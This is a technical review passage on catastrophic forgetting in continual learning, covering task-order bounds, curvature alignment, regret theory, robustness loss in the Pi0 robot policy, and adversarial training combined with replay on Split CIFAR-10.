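Although such a collection is called adversarial, its consecutive tasks are very similar, as they would be under slow natural drift. Sensor wear could in principle produce the same kind of sequence, if the change kept turning in one direction. The usual benchmarks do not test for this because their tasks change abruptly.

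A fixed cycle is safer because forgetting must eventually fade when T tasks repeat in the same order, as morning, noon and night do for a camera. For three or more tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that once the learner has completed more than T cycles, worst-case forgetting after k steps lies between roughly T²/(65k) and T²/√k.

### Random order

In the same 2022 paper, Evron and colleagues proved that if each task is drawn at random from the collection, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k. Here d is the number of weights and r is the average rank of the tasks' data, where rank is the number of independent directions in a task's inputs. The bound is weak for a model with millions of weights. Tasks can also recur, so the benefit might come from repetition instead of randomness.

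Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, separated the two causes. They shuffle the tasks once and show each task only once. After k tasks, expected forgetting is at most

min( 7/(k−1)^(1/4), (d − r + 1)/(k−1) ) · ‖w*‖²R²,

where R is the largest norm of any task's data matrix. The bound goes to zero as the sequence grows, so random order alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting. The proof assumes linear regression, training to convergence on every task, a uniformly random order and a single solution that fits all tasks. It limits the average over shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can still do worse.

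The reason is easiest to see when tasks can repeat. Each round of training moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current task, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

The squared step lengths therefore add up to at most ‖w*‖², however long the sequence is. A task on which the model does badly forces a large step, so the model can do badly on only a few tasks in the sequence. In a random order, the next task is typical of the whole collection, so a model that does well on it also does well, on average, on the old ones. When the order is chosen, the next task can be easy for the model without indicating how well it does on the others.

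This argument covers the average checkpoint. Proving that the final weights are about as good is harder, and the first results were weak. Evron and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of forgetting, so it never exceeds ½‖w*‖²R². The part of their bound that does not depend on d falls below this value only after about 38,000 tasks.

Later bounds apply to much shorter sequences. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved the rate to 1/√k, with or without repeats. When repeats are allowed, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) reached 1/k^(3/4). *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) then reached 1/k. It studies the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure that solves a system of linear equations one equation at a time. The method's update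 is the same as the one above when a task has a single example. The AI model Gemini Deep Think suggested the key inequality, and ChatGPT Pro proved it.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler proof with an explicit constant, showing that expected forgetting is at most 10R²‖w*‖²/k. This bound becomes informative after 20 tasks. The average loss over the whole collection falls at the same rate, and *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) notes that no continual-learning method can beat 1/k in the worst case. In this setting, a method that protects old knowledge can therefore improve on the worst-case rate of plain training by at most a constant factor.

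Models trained with plain training still forgot nearly everything on class-incremental Split MNIST. This is consistent with the theory, because the bounds are uninformative for a sequence of only five tasks. The theorems also concern a fixed regression problem, whereas each Split MNIST task adds new labels.

Random task order can make a benchmark too easy over longer streams. Evron and colleagues cite an experiment in which each task was a random subset of classes, and forgetting shrank as the number of tasks grew, even with ordinary training. They warn that random orders make it harder to isolate what a continual-learning method contributes, and suggest that data that changes gradually would be a harder and more relevant test.

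### Greedy orders

Sometimes a learner or its operator can choose the next task, such as which room a robot trains in. The Pythagorean equation suggests choosing the task that would move the weights furthest, since a larger step brings them closer to w*. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein et al., 2025) studies this rule and a similar one that picks the task with the largest current loss. Both rules tend to put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

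In ordinary experiments, the greedy rules beat random order. Tsipory and colleagues tested them on 50 regression tasks with random data, and on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100 in which they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. Using only 1% of the data to pick the next task did not reduce performance.

However, they also constructed collections on which both rules fail. For any d of at least 30, there are d − 1 tasks, all fitted by one solution, on which either rule ends with an average loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d) if it uses each task once. The loss therefore does not fall as the collection grows. In a random order, the expected loss on the same tasks is at most 13/√k after k tasks. This bound drops below 1/8 only at around 11,000 tasks, so the two bounds show an advantage for random order only on very long sequences.

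Allowing tasks to repeat fixes the greedy rule that takes the largest step, and its loss then falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3). The learner can also start greedily and switch to random order once the steps become small, which gives it the random-order guarantee.

An opponent who knows the learner's rule for ordering tasks can design tasks that lead it into a bad order. This depends on the order being predictable, so it does not work against a learner that shuffles. However, shuffling requires access to all the tasks in advance, so a learner that must take data as they arrive cannot do it.

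The table summarises the worst cases for linear regression, on a scale where the highest possible average loss is 1. It leaves out constant factors except in the greedy lower bound.

| Order of tasks | Worst-case average loss after k steps |
|---|---|
| Chosen by an opponent, each task once | approaches 1 |
| Greedy, each task once | can stay near 1/8 |
| Greedy (largest step), repeats allowed | at most 1/k^(1/3) |
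| Fixed cycle of T tasks | between T²/k and T²/√k |
| Random, each task once | at most 1/√k |
| Random, repeats allowed | 1/k |

### Curvature in deep networks

In a one-layer linear model, forgetting depends on how the tasks' inputs overlap. Deep networks have an additional source of forgetting, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*.

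Their analysis uses the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the old task's loss with respect to every pair of weights. At a minimum of that loss the first derivatives are zero, so if training on a new task changes the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a trained network, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions and is almost flat in most others. EWC stores one sensitivity per weight, so it misses directions that combine many weights.

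Peng and colleagues measure how strongly an update favours the sensitive directions. For a network with n weights, the alignment is

α = n · ΔᵀHΔ / ( tr(H) · ‖Δ‖² ),

where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. A random update has an α of about 1. Rearranging the formula splits forgetting into three factors:

rise in old loss ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · tr(H)/n.

The increase in loss depends on the alignment α, the squared size of the update and the average curvature. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, one with curvature 1 and the rest with curvature 0. A random update of length 1 raises the loss by 0.0005 on average. An update of the same length to the sensitive weight alone raises it by 0.5, which is 1,000 times as much, so α is 1,000.

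Real updates were strongly aligned with high-curvature directions. Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on the first task of a ten-task split of CIFAR-100, then began training on the second. Across their experiments, nearly 10% of the new-task update lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, about 170 times the share expected by chance. The alignment α was even larger, around 1,000, which is possible because it gives the sharpest directions the most weight. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

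Task similarity does not fully explain the alignment. It persisted when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. It also persisted when the new task was a randomly rotated copy of the old one, with the inputs first rescaled so that no direction stood out.

### How low-rank weights cause the alignment

Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights the network keeps from the old task. A low-rank weight matrix passes on a few directions of its input and suppresses the others. Training with the common penalty on squared weights makes a network's weight matrices approximately low-rank.

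The input to a middle layer of such a network has passed through all the earlier layers, and its error signal has come back through all the later ones. Both sets of layers filter out most directions, so the new task's gradient can only lie in a small subspace. The old task's sensitivity to this layer depends on the same two sets of layers, so its sharp directions lie in the same subspace. The new task's gradient can therefore easily align with the old task's sharp directions, which would almost never happen if they could lie anywhere in the full weight space.

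For a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices with nothing between them, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on α at the first step of new training. With L layers of width m, it is

α ≳ L·m / (2·ρ),

where ρ is an effective rank that depends on how the old task's labels relate to its inputs and on the depth L. Take two layers, a width of 784 (one unit for each pixel of an MNIST digit) and an effective rank of 10. The bound is then about 78. With a single layer there are no other layers to filter anything, ρ equals m, and the bound is only ½. In their experiments, too, the alignment became dependent on rank once the network had two layers. Results for one-layer models, including all the task-order theorems above, therefore leave this mechanism out.

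### Projecting in both directions

Gradient projection, which preserves a layer's response to its old inputs, lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100 in these experiments. The remaining alignment comes from the layers after the one being updated. Early layers are affected most because many layers filter their error signals, while few or none filter their inputs.

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose backGP, which adds a second projection for the error signals. The usual projected gradient, from the first section, is g − gMMᵀ, where the columns of M are the main directions of the old inputs. backGP also collects the main directions of the old task's gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. With these as the columns of N, the update becomes (I − NNᵀ)(g − gMMᵀ).

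They tested it on three gradient projection methods and three streams, two from CIFAR-100 and one from Tiny-ImageNet. They also used spectral regularisation, which helps the network learn new tasks by pushing each weight matrix towards one that scales all directions equally. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of Saha and colleagues' gradient projection memory on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks.

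| Method | Right after learning each task | After all 20 tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection memory | 88.08 | 69.95 | 18.13 |
| With spectral regularisation | 92.45 | 77.56 | 14.89 |
| With spectral regularisation and backGP | 90.10 | 89.75 | 0.35 |

backGP cost about two points of plasticity here and removed nearly all of the forgetting. Across all nine combinations of method and stream, it reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9 points on average. The paper's headline gains of 10.8 and 12.7 points also include the effect of spectral regularisation.

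These experiments also support the explanation. On the ten-task stream, backGP reduced the alignment, while the size of the updates and the average curvature stayed the same or rose. To the extent that the three-factor formula holds, forgetting must therefore have fallen mainly because the alignment did.

### Is this forgetting adversarial?

Peng and colleagues describe training on a new task as an implicit adversarial attack on old knowledge. The comparison is mathematically useful because an attack on an image also concentrates a small change in the most damaging directions. By the definitions used here, however, this is forgetting under natural shift, since the update comes from ordinary training on clean data and is not chosen to harm the old task.

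The update is also much less harmful than an adversary could make it. An adversary free to choose any weight change of a given size would put all of it in the single sharpest direction. New-task training put about a tenth of its update in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, which is still far more than a random update would put there.

The proof covers only the first step of training on the new task, in a deep linear network whose new data are a random rotation of the old. It also assumes a penalty on squared weights and an old task that the network has learned almost perfectly. For ordinary non-linear networks, the evidence is experimental, and Peng and colleagues leave open what causes the alignment. They suggest that research on adversarial examples could help explain forgetting, but they did not test whether reducing the alignment makes a network more robust to perturbed inputs.

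### Regret and partly hostile data

Online learning theory has its own way of handling hostile data. In each round t the learner commits to weights wₜ, the environment then reveals a loss function fₜ, and the learner incurs the loss fₜ(wₜ). The learner's regret after T rounds is

Σₜ fₜ(wₜ) − min over u of Σₜ fₜ(u),

which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss in the long run is no worse than that of those fixed weights.

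Fixed weights are a poor comparison when the right answer keeps changing, so dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence u₁, …, u_T. A sequence that changes more is harder to match. In *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) measure the change by the sequence's path length, Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖.

Real data are rarely either purely random or fully hostile. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, introduced the stochastically extended adversarial model for the cases in between. In each round an opponent chooses a probability distribution, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far, and chance then draws the data from it. Two quantities describe the difficulty. The variance σ² measures how noisy the gradients are within a round, and the variation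 Σ² measures how far the average gradient moves from one round to the next. With σ̄ and Σ̄ as the square roots of their averages over all rounds, expected regret is at most of order

B(σ̄ + Σ̄)√T + βB²,

where B is the width of the region of allowed weights and β limits how quickly the gradients can change. If the distribution never changes, Σ̄ is zero and only noise matters. If the opponent dictates every data point, σ̄ is zero and the bound matches the usual worst case. The bound is tight up to constant factors.

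The model also covers a steady stream that an opponent corrupts. In an extended version, *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023), Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues show that a total corruption of C adds at most order B√(GC) to the regret, where G is the largest gradient length, so quadrupling the corruption only doubles this term. For slow drift, they bound dynamic regret, which grows more slowly than T if the drift per round shrinks quickly enough as T grows. All these results require losses that are convex on average, a condition deep networks do not meet. Zhao and colleagues removed the need for a bounded region of weights and gave the first dynamic regret guarantee for the model without one.

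*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) instead limits the opponent to a fixed class of input distributions. It distinguishes an oblivious opponent, which fixes every choice in advance, from an adaptive one, which reacts to the learner. Some problems are learnable against an oblivious opponent but not against an adaptive one. For linear classifiers, however, the same classes of distributions are learnable against both, although learning speed may differ.

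We can infer little about forgetting from a regret guarantee, even one that holds against an adversary. Regret measures each set of weights only on the current round, so it leaves out the final weights' loss on earlier tasks. In the example with 100 small turns, the model's losses on each new task, measured just before training on it, add up to 0.024. The best fixed weights, w*, have no loss, so the total regret is also 0.024. Yet the final loss on task 1 is 0.98. In this setting, the Pythagorean equation limits total regret to 1 for every task order, including those that make the model forget almost everything.

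Forgetting adds to regret only if an old task returns. The task order that reduces regret can even be the opposite of the one that reduces forgetting. Tsipory and colleagues point out that similar consecutive tasks help a learner that must predict well during training, while dissimilar ones tend to give better final performance across all tasks.

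## Losing robustness to natural shifts while accuracy holds

A model can maintain its performance on an old task under the original conditions while getting worse at the same task under changed conditions. In the retention notation, A(k, i, clean) stays level as k grows, while A(k, i, p) falls for some natural perturbation p. The clearest evidence comes from robot control, where replay had seemed to almost eliminate forgetting.

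### Old robot tasks under new conditions

Pi0 is a pretrained robot policy that takes camera images, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction, and outputs the arm's next movements. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. In the Spatial set, the robot picks up a bowl from ten different places, and in the Object set, it puts ten different groceries in a basket. The Goal set varies the action within one scene, and LIBERO-10 varies nearly everything.

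When Pi0 learned the Object tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, its negative backward transfer was 0.70, with success rates measured from 0 to 1. EWC lowered this only to 0.61. Replaying 1,000 stored frames per task, about a fifth of each task's data, lowered it to −0.007, which means old tasks improved very slightly.

Ruiz and colleagues reproduced this result with the same task order and amount of replay. They then tested the checkpoints on LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the tasks but changes the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot's starting pose or wording of the instruction, or adds sensor noise. The frames stored for replay show none of these changes. The table gives success rates and later losses, with the perturbed figures averaged over all seven changes.

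| Task set | Normal: success right after learning | Normal: later loss | Perturbed: success right after learning | Perturbed: later loss | Perturbed: largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The policy is weaker under perturbation right after it learns a task, because it has never seen the new conditions, and it gets worse with later training. On Spatial, success under perturbation drops by 0.27 at first and by another 0.40 during later training, although success under normal conditions barely changes. The later drop is the larger of the two on every set except LIBERO-10, and success under perturbation often fell to about zero after only one or two further tasks.

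LIBERO-10's loss is small because the policy had little robustness to lose there. The last column gives the loss for a policy that forgot every earlier task at once. This is 0.9 times the success rate right after learning, because the tenth task always counts as zero, and it assumes that the tenth task is about as hard as the others. The losses on Goal and LIBERO-10 both reach this limit, so the policy lost practically all its robustness on them. It lost about 85% on Spatial and Object.

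Right after learning, changed lighting did the least damage of the seven changes on every set except Goal, where sensor noise did slightly less. A new starting pose did the most damage on Spatial and Object, where it cut success to 0.26 and 0.21, and a moved camera did the most on LIBERO-10. Some of these figures rest on little data because a few tasks have only four test scenes under changed lighting.

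Training in sequence may not fully explain Pi0's loss of robustness. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that even a single round of fine-tuning can damage the robustness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Pi0 might therefore have lost robustness through long training on a narrow set of scenes, even without a change of task. Training the same policy for as long on all ten tasks together would be a useful control, but Ruiz and colleagues ran only one training regime. A different robot model, *ΔWAM* (2026), shows that the perturbed tasks are solvable. After fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, it reached 87.8% success on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks. However, Pi0 and ΔWAM differ in too many ways for the gap between their results to measure the effect of training in sequence.

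The experiments tested only one policy, in simulation, and the perturbations were not chosen to defeat it. The result therefore applies only to natural shift, and an attacker's perturbations could degrade performance on old tasks in a different pattern.

### Tracing the failure inside the policy

Ruiz and colleagues first tested whether each perturbation causes its own kind of failure. For each perturbation, they listed the success rates of every later checkpoint on every earlier task, then correlated the lists. The average correlation was 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object, and no pair fell below 0.53. If moving the camera caused its own kind of failure, its list should have differed from the others. On Goal and LIBERO-10, almost every entry was zero, so there was too little variation to correlate.

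Easy tasks could create such a pattern by staying easy under every perturbation. Adjusting for success under normal conditions hardly changed the correlations, which became 0.72 and 0.81. Differences between tasks could still explain part of the pattern, because some tasks may be easier to carry over to new conditions without being easier in their original form.

Ruiz and colleagues next examined the policy's internal features, which exist even where success is zero. They measured the distance between features from normal and perturbed scenes, and how much a task's features changed as the policy learned later tasks. Both measurements again followed similar patterns across perturbations, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.84 on all four sets. This suggests a common cause, though the evidence is correlational and no experiment intervened on the features.

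To find where the change happens, they compared features from the checkpoint that had just learned a task with features from the final checkpoint. They fed both checkpoints the same recorded scenes, since a robot that acts differently soon sees different images. They took features at three points:

- After the vision encoder, features from perturbed scenes drifted about as little as those from normal scenes. The gap was at most 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.
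- After the layers that combine images with the instruction, perturbed features drifted slightly more, and did so consistently.
- In the action module, the gap was largest and also the most variable.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because the recordings came from different checkpoints. Those of normal scenes came from the final checkpoint, but it failed too often under perturbation, so those of perturbed scenes came from earlier ones. Liu, Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion about where forgetting occurs. They swapped parts between checkpoints of a policy with a very small replay memory, which forgets under normal conditions too. Replacing the vision-language part with a later version did more harm than replacing the action module. The two findings are compatible because a small change in the combined features may be enough to make the action module fail.

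The last step used linear probes, which are simple regressions that try to read a known quantity from the features. Here the quantities were the position of the robot's wrist and that of the object it had to move. Ruiz and colleagues compared three versions:

1. Probes that they trained and tested on normal scenes did well.
2. Probes that they trained on normal scenes and tested on perturbed ones did worst of the three in 96.6% of cases for the wrist and 92.9% for the object. For the object they usually did worse than a constant guess at the average position.
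3. Probes that they trained and tested on perturbed scenes recovered much of the accuracy in most cases, though not all of it.

So the features of a perturbed scene still contain the object's position, but in a form that a readout fitted to normal scenes cannot use. The object's position is better evidence of this than the arm's, because Pi0 receives the arm's position as an input. But these percentages pool the checkpoints, so they do not show whether the mismatch grew as the policy learned more tasks, and only a growing mismatch would explain forgetting.

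Related evidence suggests that lost skills can survive in some form. When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained Pi0 on tasks it seemed to have forgotten, starting with the vision-language part from later in training, it regained its peak success in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy without pretraining usually needed more steps than it had the first time. They tested this only under normal conditions, so it is unclear whether a short round of training on perturbed scenes would restore the lost robustness as quickly.

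### What replay leaves unprotected

Every frame in the replay memory shows the original conditions. A weight change that affects behaviour only when the camera has moved doesn't change the loss on the new data or the memory, so training does nothing to prevent it. The usual test of forgetting uses the same conditions as the memory, so replay can score perfectly on it even if the model has become less robust to camera movement.

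Replay might also harm robustness by overfitting the policy to a few frames. Ruiz and colleagues used batches of eight frames, half of them from memory, for 10,000 steps per task. During the second task, all 40,000 replayed frames come from the 1,000 stored for the first, so the policy trains on each about 40 times, compared with about 16 times when it first learned that task from the full data. Overfitting would be consistent with how quickly robustness disappeared, but testing this explanation would require runs with different memory sizes.

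Image models offer some support. CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, meaning it can classify images into categories it was never fine-tuned on. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trained several CLIP-based learners on CIFAR-100 in sequence, then tested this ability on other image collections. The three replay methods lost more of it than the methods without replay, and the paper suggests that replay overfits to the trained tasks. However, the replay methods also differ from the others in other respects, and some learners without replay improved on one collection. *STABLE* (2026) followed CLIP through ten tasks of ordinary training and found that zero-shot accuracy declined step by step, most clearly on photographs of food. Both papers tested categories outside the training sequence, so they show damage to general abilities but provide little evidence about old tasks in new conditions.

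The quality of the memory matters as well as its variety. *BBR-Net* (2026) trained a model to outline structures in heart scans from one dataset and then from a second, and damaged only the stored outlines from the first. The model's final score on the first dataset, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, was 0.848 instead of 0.890, while performance on the second held steady. The model forgot more because the replayed outlines were wrong, so replaying them more would not have helped.

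### Corrupted images and sensor readings

Outside robotics, researchers have rarely measured how robustness to corruption changes over a task sequence. An experiment in *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* comes close. The paper's method, SACK, changes the order in which the network sees new examples. At the start of each task it favours classes that resemble what the network has already learned, and by the end it samples all classes equally. Adding SACK to iCaRL often raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points on mildly or moderately corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but the gain almost disappeared at the highest severity.

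The paper interprets this as better retention under corruption, but higher accuracy can also come from learning each task better in the first place. That seems to have happened on clean images, where final accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.5% while backward transfer worsened from −17.9 to −19.6 points. The paper gives no forgetting figures for the corrupted images, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from retention.

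A mismatch like the one in Pi0 can also arise in image classifiers. Some methods freeze the classifier for each old task while the network beneath it keeps changing, so old classifiers receive features they were not trained on. Tran, Vargas and Than (2026), in *LCA*, correct this by retraining all the classifiers on artificial features, which they draw from a stored mean and covariance for each class. For class i they minimise

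Lᵢ = E[ℓ(z)] + λ E[ |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ],

where z and z′ are two such features of the class, ℓ is the classifier's loss and λ is usually 0.1. The second term penalises a classifier whose loss varies a lot between examples of one class.

After ten tasks on CIFAR-100, this repair raised accuracy by just over 2 points on corrupted images and by 2.5 on a companion set with small rotations, shifts and noise. Accuracy on clean images, averaged over the sequence, rose by 2 points, from 92.8% to 94.8%. Because the repair helped about equally in all conditions, the result doesn't show that the classifiers had lost robustness in particular. The stored statistics describe clean images, so there is no obvious reason for the repair to restore robustness specifically.

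Noise in the training stream could in principle protect a learner by exposing it to imperfect data. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* tests a model that learns to recognise bearing faults from vibration readings across 18 combinations of bearing type, machine condition and speed, and replays a tenth of the old data. Forgetting was 0.47 points with mild noise in the training data, 0.29 with moderate noise and 0.51 with heavy noise. The paper suggests that moderate noise acted as regularisation.

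These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. Forgetting ranged from 0.37 to 0.82 points when only the order of the 18 domains changed. There is also no separate noise-free run for comparison, because the "baseline" figures are identical to those for heavy noise. The ranking reverses when measured by backward transfer. The paper's average accuracies imply a backward transfer of about +0.41 points with mild noise, +0.30 with moderate noise and +0.51 with heavy noise, which makes moderate noise the worst of the three. The safest reading is that this learner forgot very little at any noise level.

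### Replaying altered examples

If replay protects only the conditions it contains, the obvious remedy is to add more conditions to the memory. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this on a task sequence and measured robustness on the old tasks. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) comes closest. It trains image models on randomly altered copies of their data and finds that they forget earlier alterations as they train on new ones. Storing and replaying altered copies improved performance and made training steadier. However, the copies had to differ clearly from the originals, and strong results required keeping more than half of the copies, whereas Pi0's memory held only a fifth of each task's original data.

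The choice of alterations matters too. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) fine-tuned Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0, on demonstrations that each contained a single LIBERO-Plus change. Success under several simultaneous changes rose by only 10.9 points. A training set designed around the model's measured weaknesses gave a larger gain with fewer demonstrations. The study covered one round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how long the policy would keep these gains.

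A policy trained by reinforcement learning, from its own attempts at a task, may need less protection. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that such policies remained stable through sequential fine-tuning even when visual and physical conditions varied from task to task. But those policies were trained under the varied conditions, whereas Ruiz and colleagues tested old tasks under conditions absent from the policy's training.

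When a robot learns from demonstrations, some alterations are easy to add to its training data. Each time the learner draws a stored frame from memory, software can darken it, add noise to it or reword its instruction, and the recorded movements remain correct. A new camera position is harder to add because a single frame does not show what the scene looks like from elsewhere. A new starting pose, which did the most damage on Spatial and Object, requires different movements, so someone has to record new demonstrations or generate them in a simulator.

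## How adversarial robustness is lost and kept across tasks

The robots in Ruiz and colleagues' experiments lost robustness to natural changes. In the experiments below, the tasks also arrive as natural shift, usually as new classes with clean training data. The adversary perturbs the inputs only at test time.

Standard continual-learning methods do not protect against adversarial attacks. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023, first released in 2022), Khan, Zaidi and colleagues attacked seven of them, including EWC, iCaRL and replay from a generative model. They tested task-, domain- and class-incremental settings with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a chosen error. An attacker could make a model misclassify images of any class, from the current task or an earlier one, as a chosen class from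 another task. This is unsurprising, because none of the seven methods was designed to resist such attacks and undefended networks generally fail against them. The results also don't show whether learning more tasks makes a model easier to attack.

### Adversarial training on top of replay

The obvious response is adversarial training on every task. Mi and colleagues combined it with experience replay, the simplest replay method, which stores randomly chosen old images. They used PGD to perturb both the new and the stored images before training the network on them. The table gives results on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 after all five tasks, in per cent, with forgetting in percentage points.

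| Training | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Clean forgetting | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 200 | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 |
| Replay with adversarial training | 200 | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 |
| Replay | 5,120 | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 |
| Replay with adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 |
| Adversarial training in sequence, no replay | 0 | 19.34 | 91.93 | 15.65 |
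| Adversarial training on all data at once | all | 79.33 | – | 50.93 |

With 200 stored images, adversarial training adds 17.6 points of accuracy under attack, but this gain is weak evidence of robustness on old tasks. A model that recognises only the last two classes can score up to 20%, and adversarial training without replay reaches 15.65% by doing roughly that. Replaying 200 images adds only 2.2 points to the 15.65%.

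The larger memory holds about a tenth of the training set. It brings clean accuracy to 78% of what adversarial training achieves on all the data at once, but accuracy under PGD to only 54%. Robustness on old tasks therefore seems to need more old data than clean accuracy does.

### How training on a new class suppresses an old one

Mi and colleagues trace the extra forgetting to the gradient of the usual classification loss. A network gives each class i a raw score hᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities fᵢ. For an image whose correct class is y, the loss is −log f_y. Its derivative with respect to a logit is

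∂loss/∂hᵢ = fᵢ for every wrong class i, and f_y − 1 for the correct class.

The probability on a wrong class is therefore also the strength with which training pushes that class's logit down.

Suppose a network has learned to recognize cats and is now learning to recognize ships. It gives a clean picture of a ship a 0.10 probability of being a cat, so the gradient on the cat logit is 0.10. PGD then alters the picture to make the network err, which raises both the cat probability and the gradient to 0.40. Training on the altered picture therefore pushes the cat logit down four times as hard as training on the clean one.

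Training on the attacked ship image moves the weights behind the "cat" output away from that image's features. Real cats share some of those features, so their cat scores fall too. The new data contain no cats, so only the stored cats can push the scores back up. For a stored cat, the gradient on the cat logit is f_cat − 1, which is close to zero once the network has memorised the image. A small set of stored images is easy to memorise, so it probably does little to counter the fall in cat scores.

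Mi and colleagues' account describes a tendency, because an attack does not always favour an old class. It could make the ship look like a truck, which is part of the same task, and then the push on "cat" might not grow at all. They found that attacked images produced larger gradients than clean ones throughout training with 200 stored images. This fits the explanation, but they measured the overall size of the gradient, which does not isolate the push on old classes.

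In the task-incremental setting, the model chooses only between the two classes of a known task, so lowering both logits equally does not change its prediction. Adversarial training still increased clean forgetting there, but only from 5.0 to 10.2 points, which supports suppressed logits as an explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. But accuracy under PGD fell by 36.9 points on earlier tasks, so suppressed logits cannot be the only reason that robustness disappears.

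### Too few old images to attack

The second problem is with the attacks that the learner generates during training. PGD creates them by following the gradient of the current model. When the memory holds few images of an old class, the model overfits them, and its gradients reflect quirks of those images more than the class as a whole. The model then trains on perturbations that differ from those a well-trained robust model would face.

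Mi and colleagues compared the direction of these gradients with the direction in a model adversarially trained on all the data at once. The two were more similar with 5,120 stored images than with 200. This is limited evidence, because a model that has forgotten its old classes would have different gradients anyway.

They call the problem gradient obfuscation, which usually means that attacks fail because the gradients are useless. That does not seem to happen here. With 200 stored images, accuracy was 17.86% under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack, so PGD was not missing many errors. If the explanation is right, the problem harms the quality of the training examples.

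### Calibrated logits and more robust memories

Mi and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. The first is logit calibration. Before computing the loss, it replaces each logit hᵢ with

hᵢ − vᵢ,

where the correction vᵢ is larger for past classes than for current ones. The correction depends on how many samples each class has and on a tuned constant.

In the ship example, suppose the correction lowers the cat logit by 1.39 relative to the others. This divides the odds of "cat" by four, since e^1.39 is about 4. The probability falls from 0.40 to 0.14, so training pushes the cat logit down less. For a stored cat, the correction gives the new classes more probability within the loss, so training pushes their logits down harder. The network has outputs for all ten classes from the start, so a further adjustment applies the average correction to classes that have not yet arrived. Without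 this adjustment, training suppresses their outputs before their tasks begin.

The second remedy is robustness-aware replay. PGD takes ten steps on each training image, and the method counts the steps at which the network misclassifies the perturbed image. It stores a random selection of the images with a count below five, which excludes those close to the decision boundary. The count requires no computation beyond the attack itself. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, one pass through the data took 358 seconds with both remedies and 356 without them, compared with 1,787 seconds for adversarial training on all the data at once.

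Mi and colleagues tested each component with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that learns from clean images and penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked versions. The table gives class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean forgetting | Accuracy under PGD | Forgetting under PGD |
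|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with TRADES | 22.42 | 77.25 | 15.72 | 64.95 |
| + logit calibration | 37.88 | 21.76 | 18.58 | 21.77 |
| + robustness-aware replay | 37.45 | 10.29 | 19.81 | 9.61 |
| + adjustment for future classes | 43.34 | 33.40 | 19.85 | 30.78 |

Forgetting under attack falls from 65 points in the first row to 10 in the third, but accuracy under attack rises by only four points. Part of the drop in forgetting must therefore come from the network learning the tasks less robustly to begin with. A task's best accuracy equals its final accuracy plus its forgetting, so the best accuracies on the four earlier tasks average at least 65% in the first row. In the third row they average at most 34%, even if the last task contributes nothing to the final score. The full method recovers some of this plasticity, but its average is still at most 56%.

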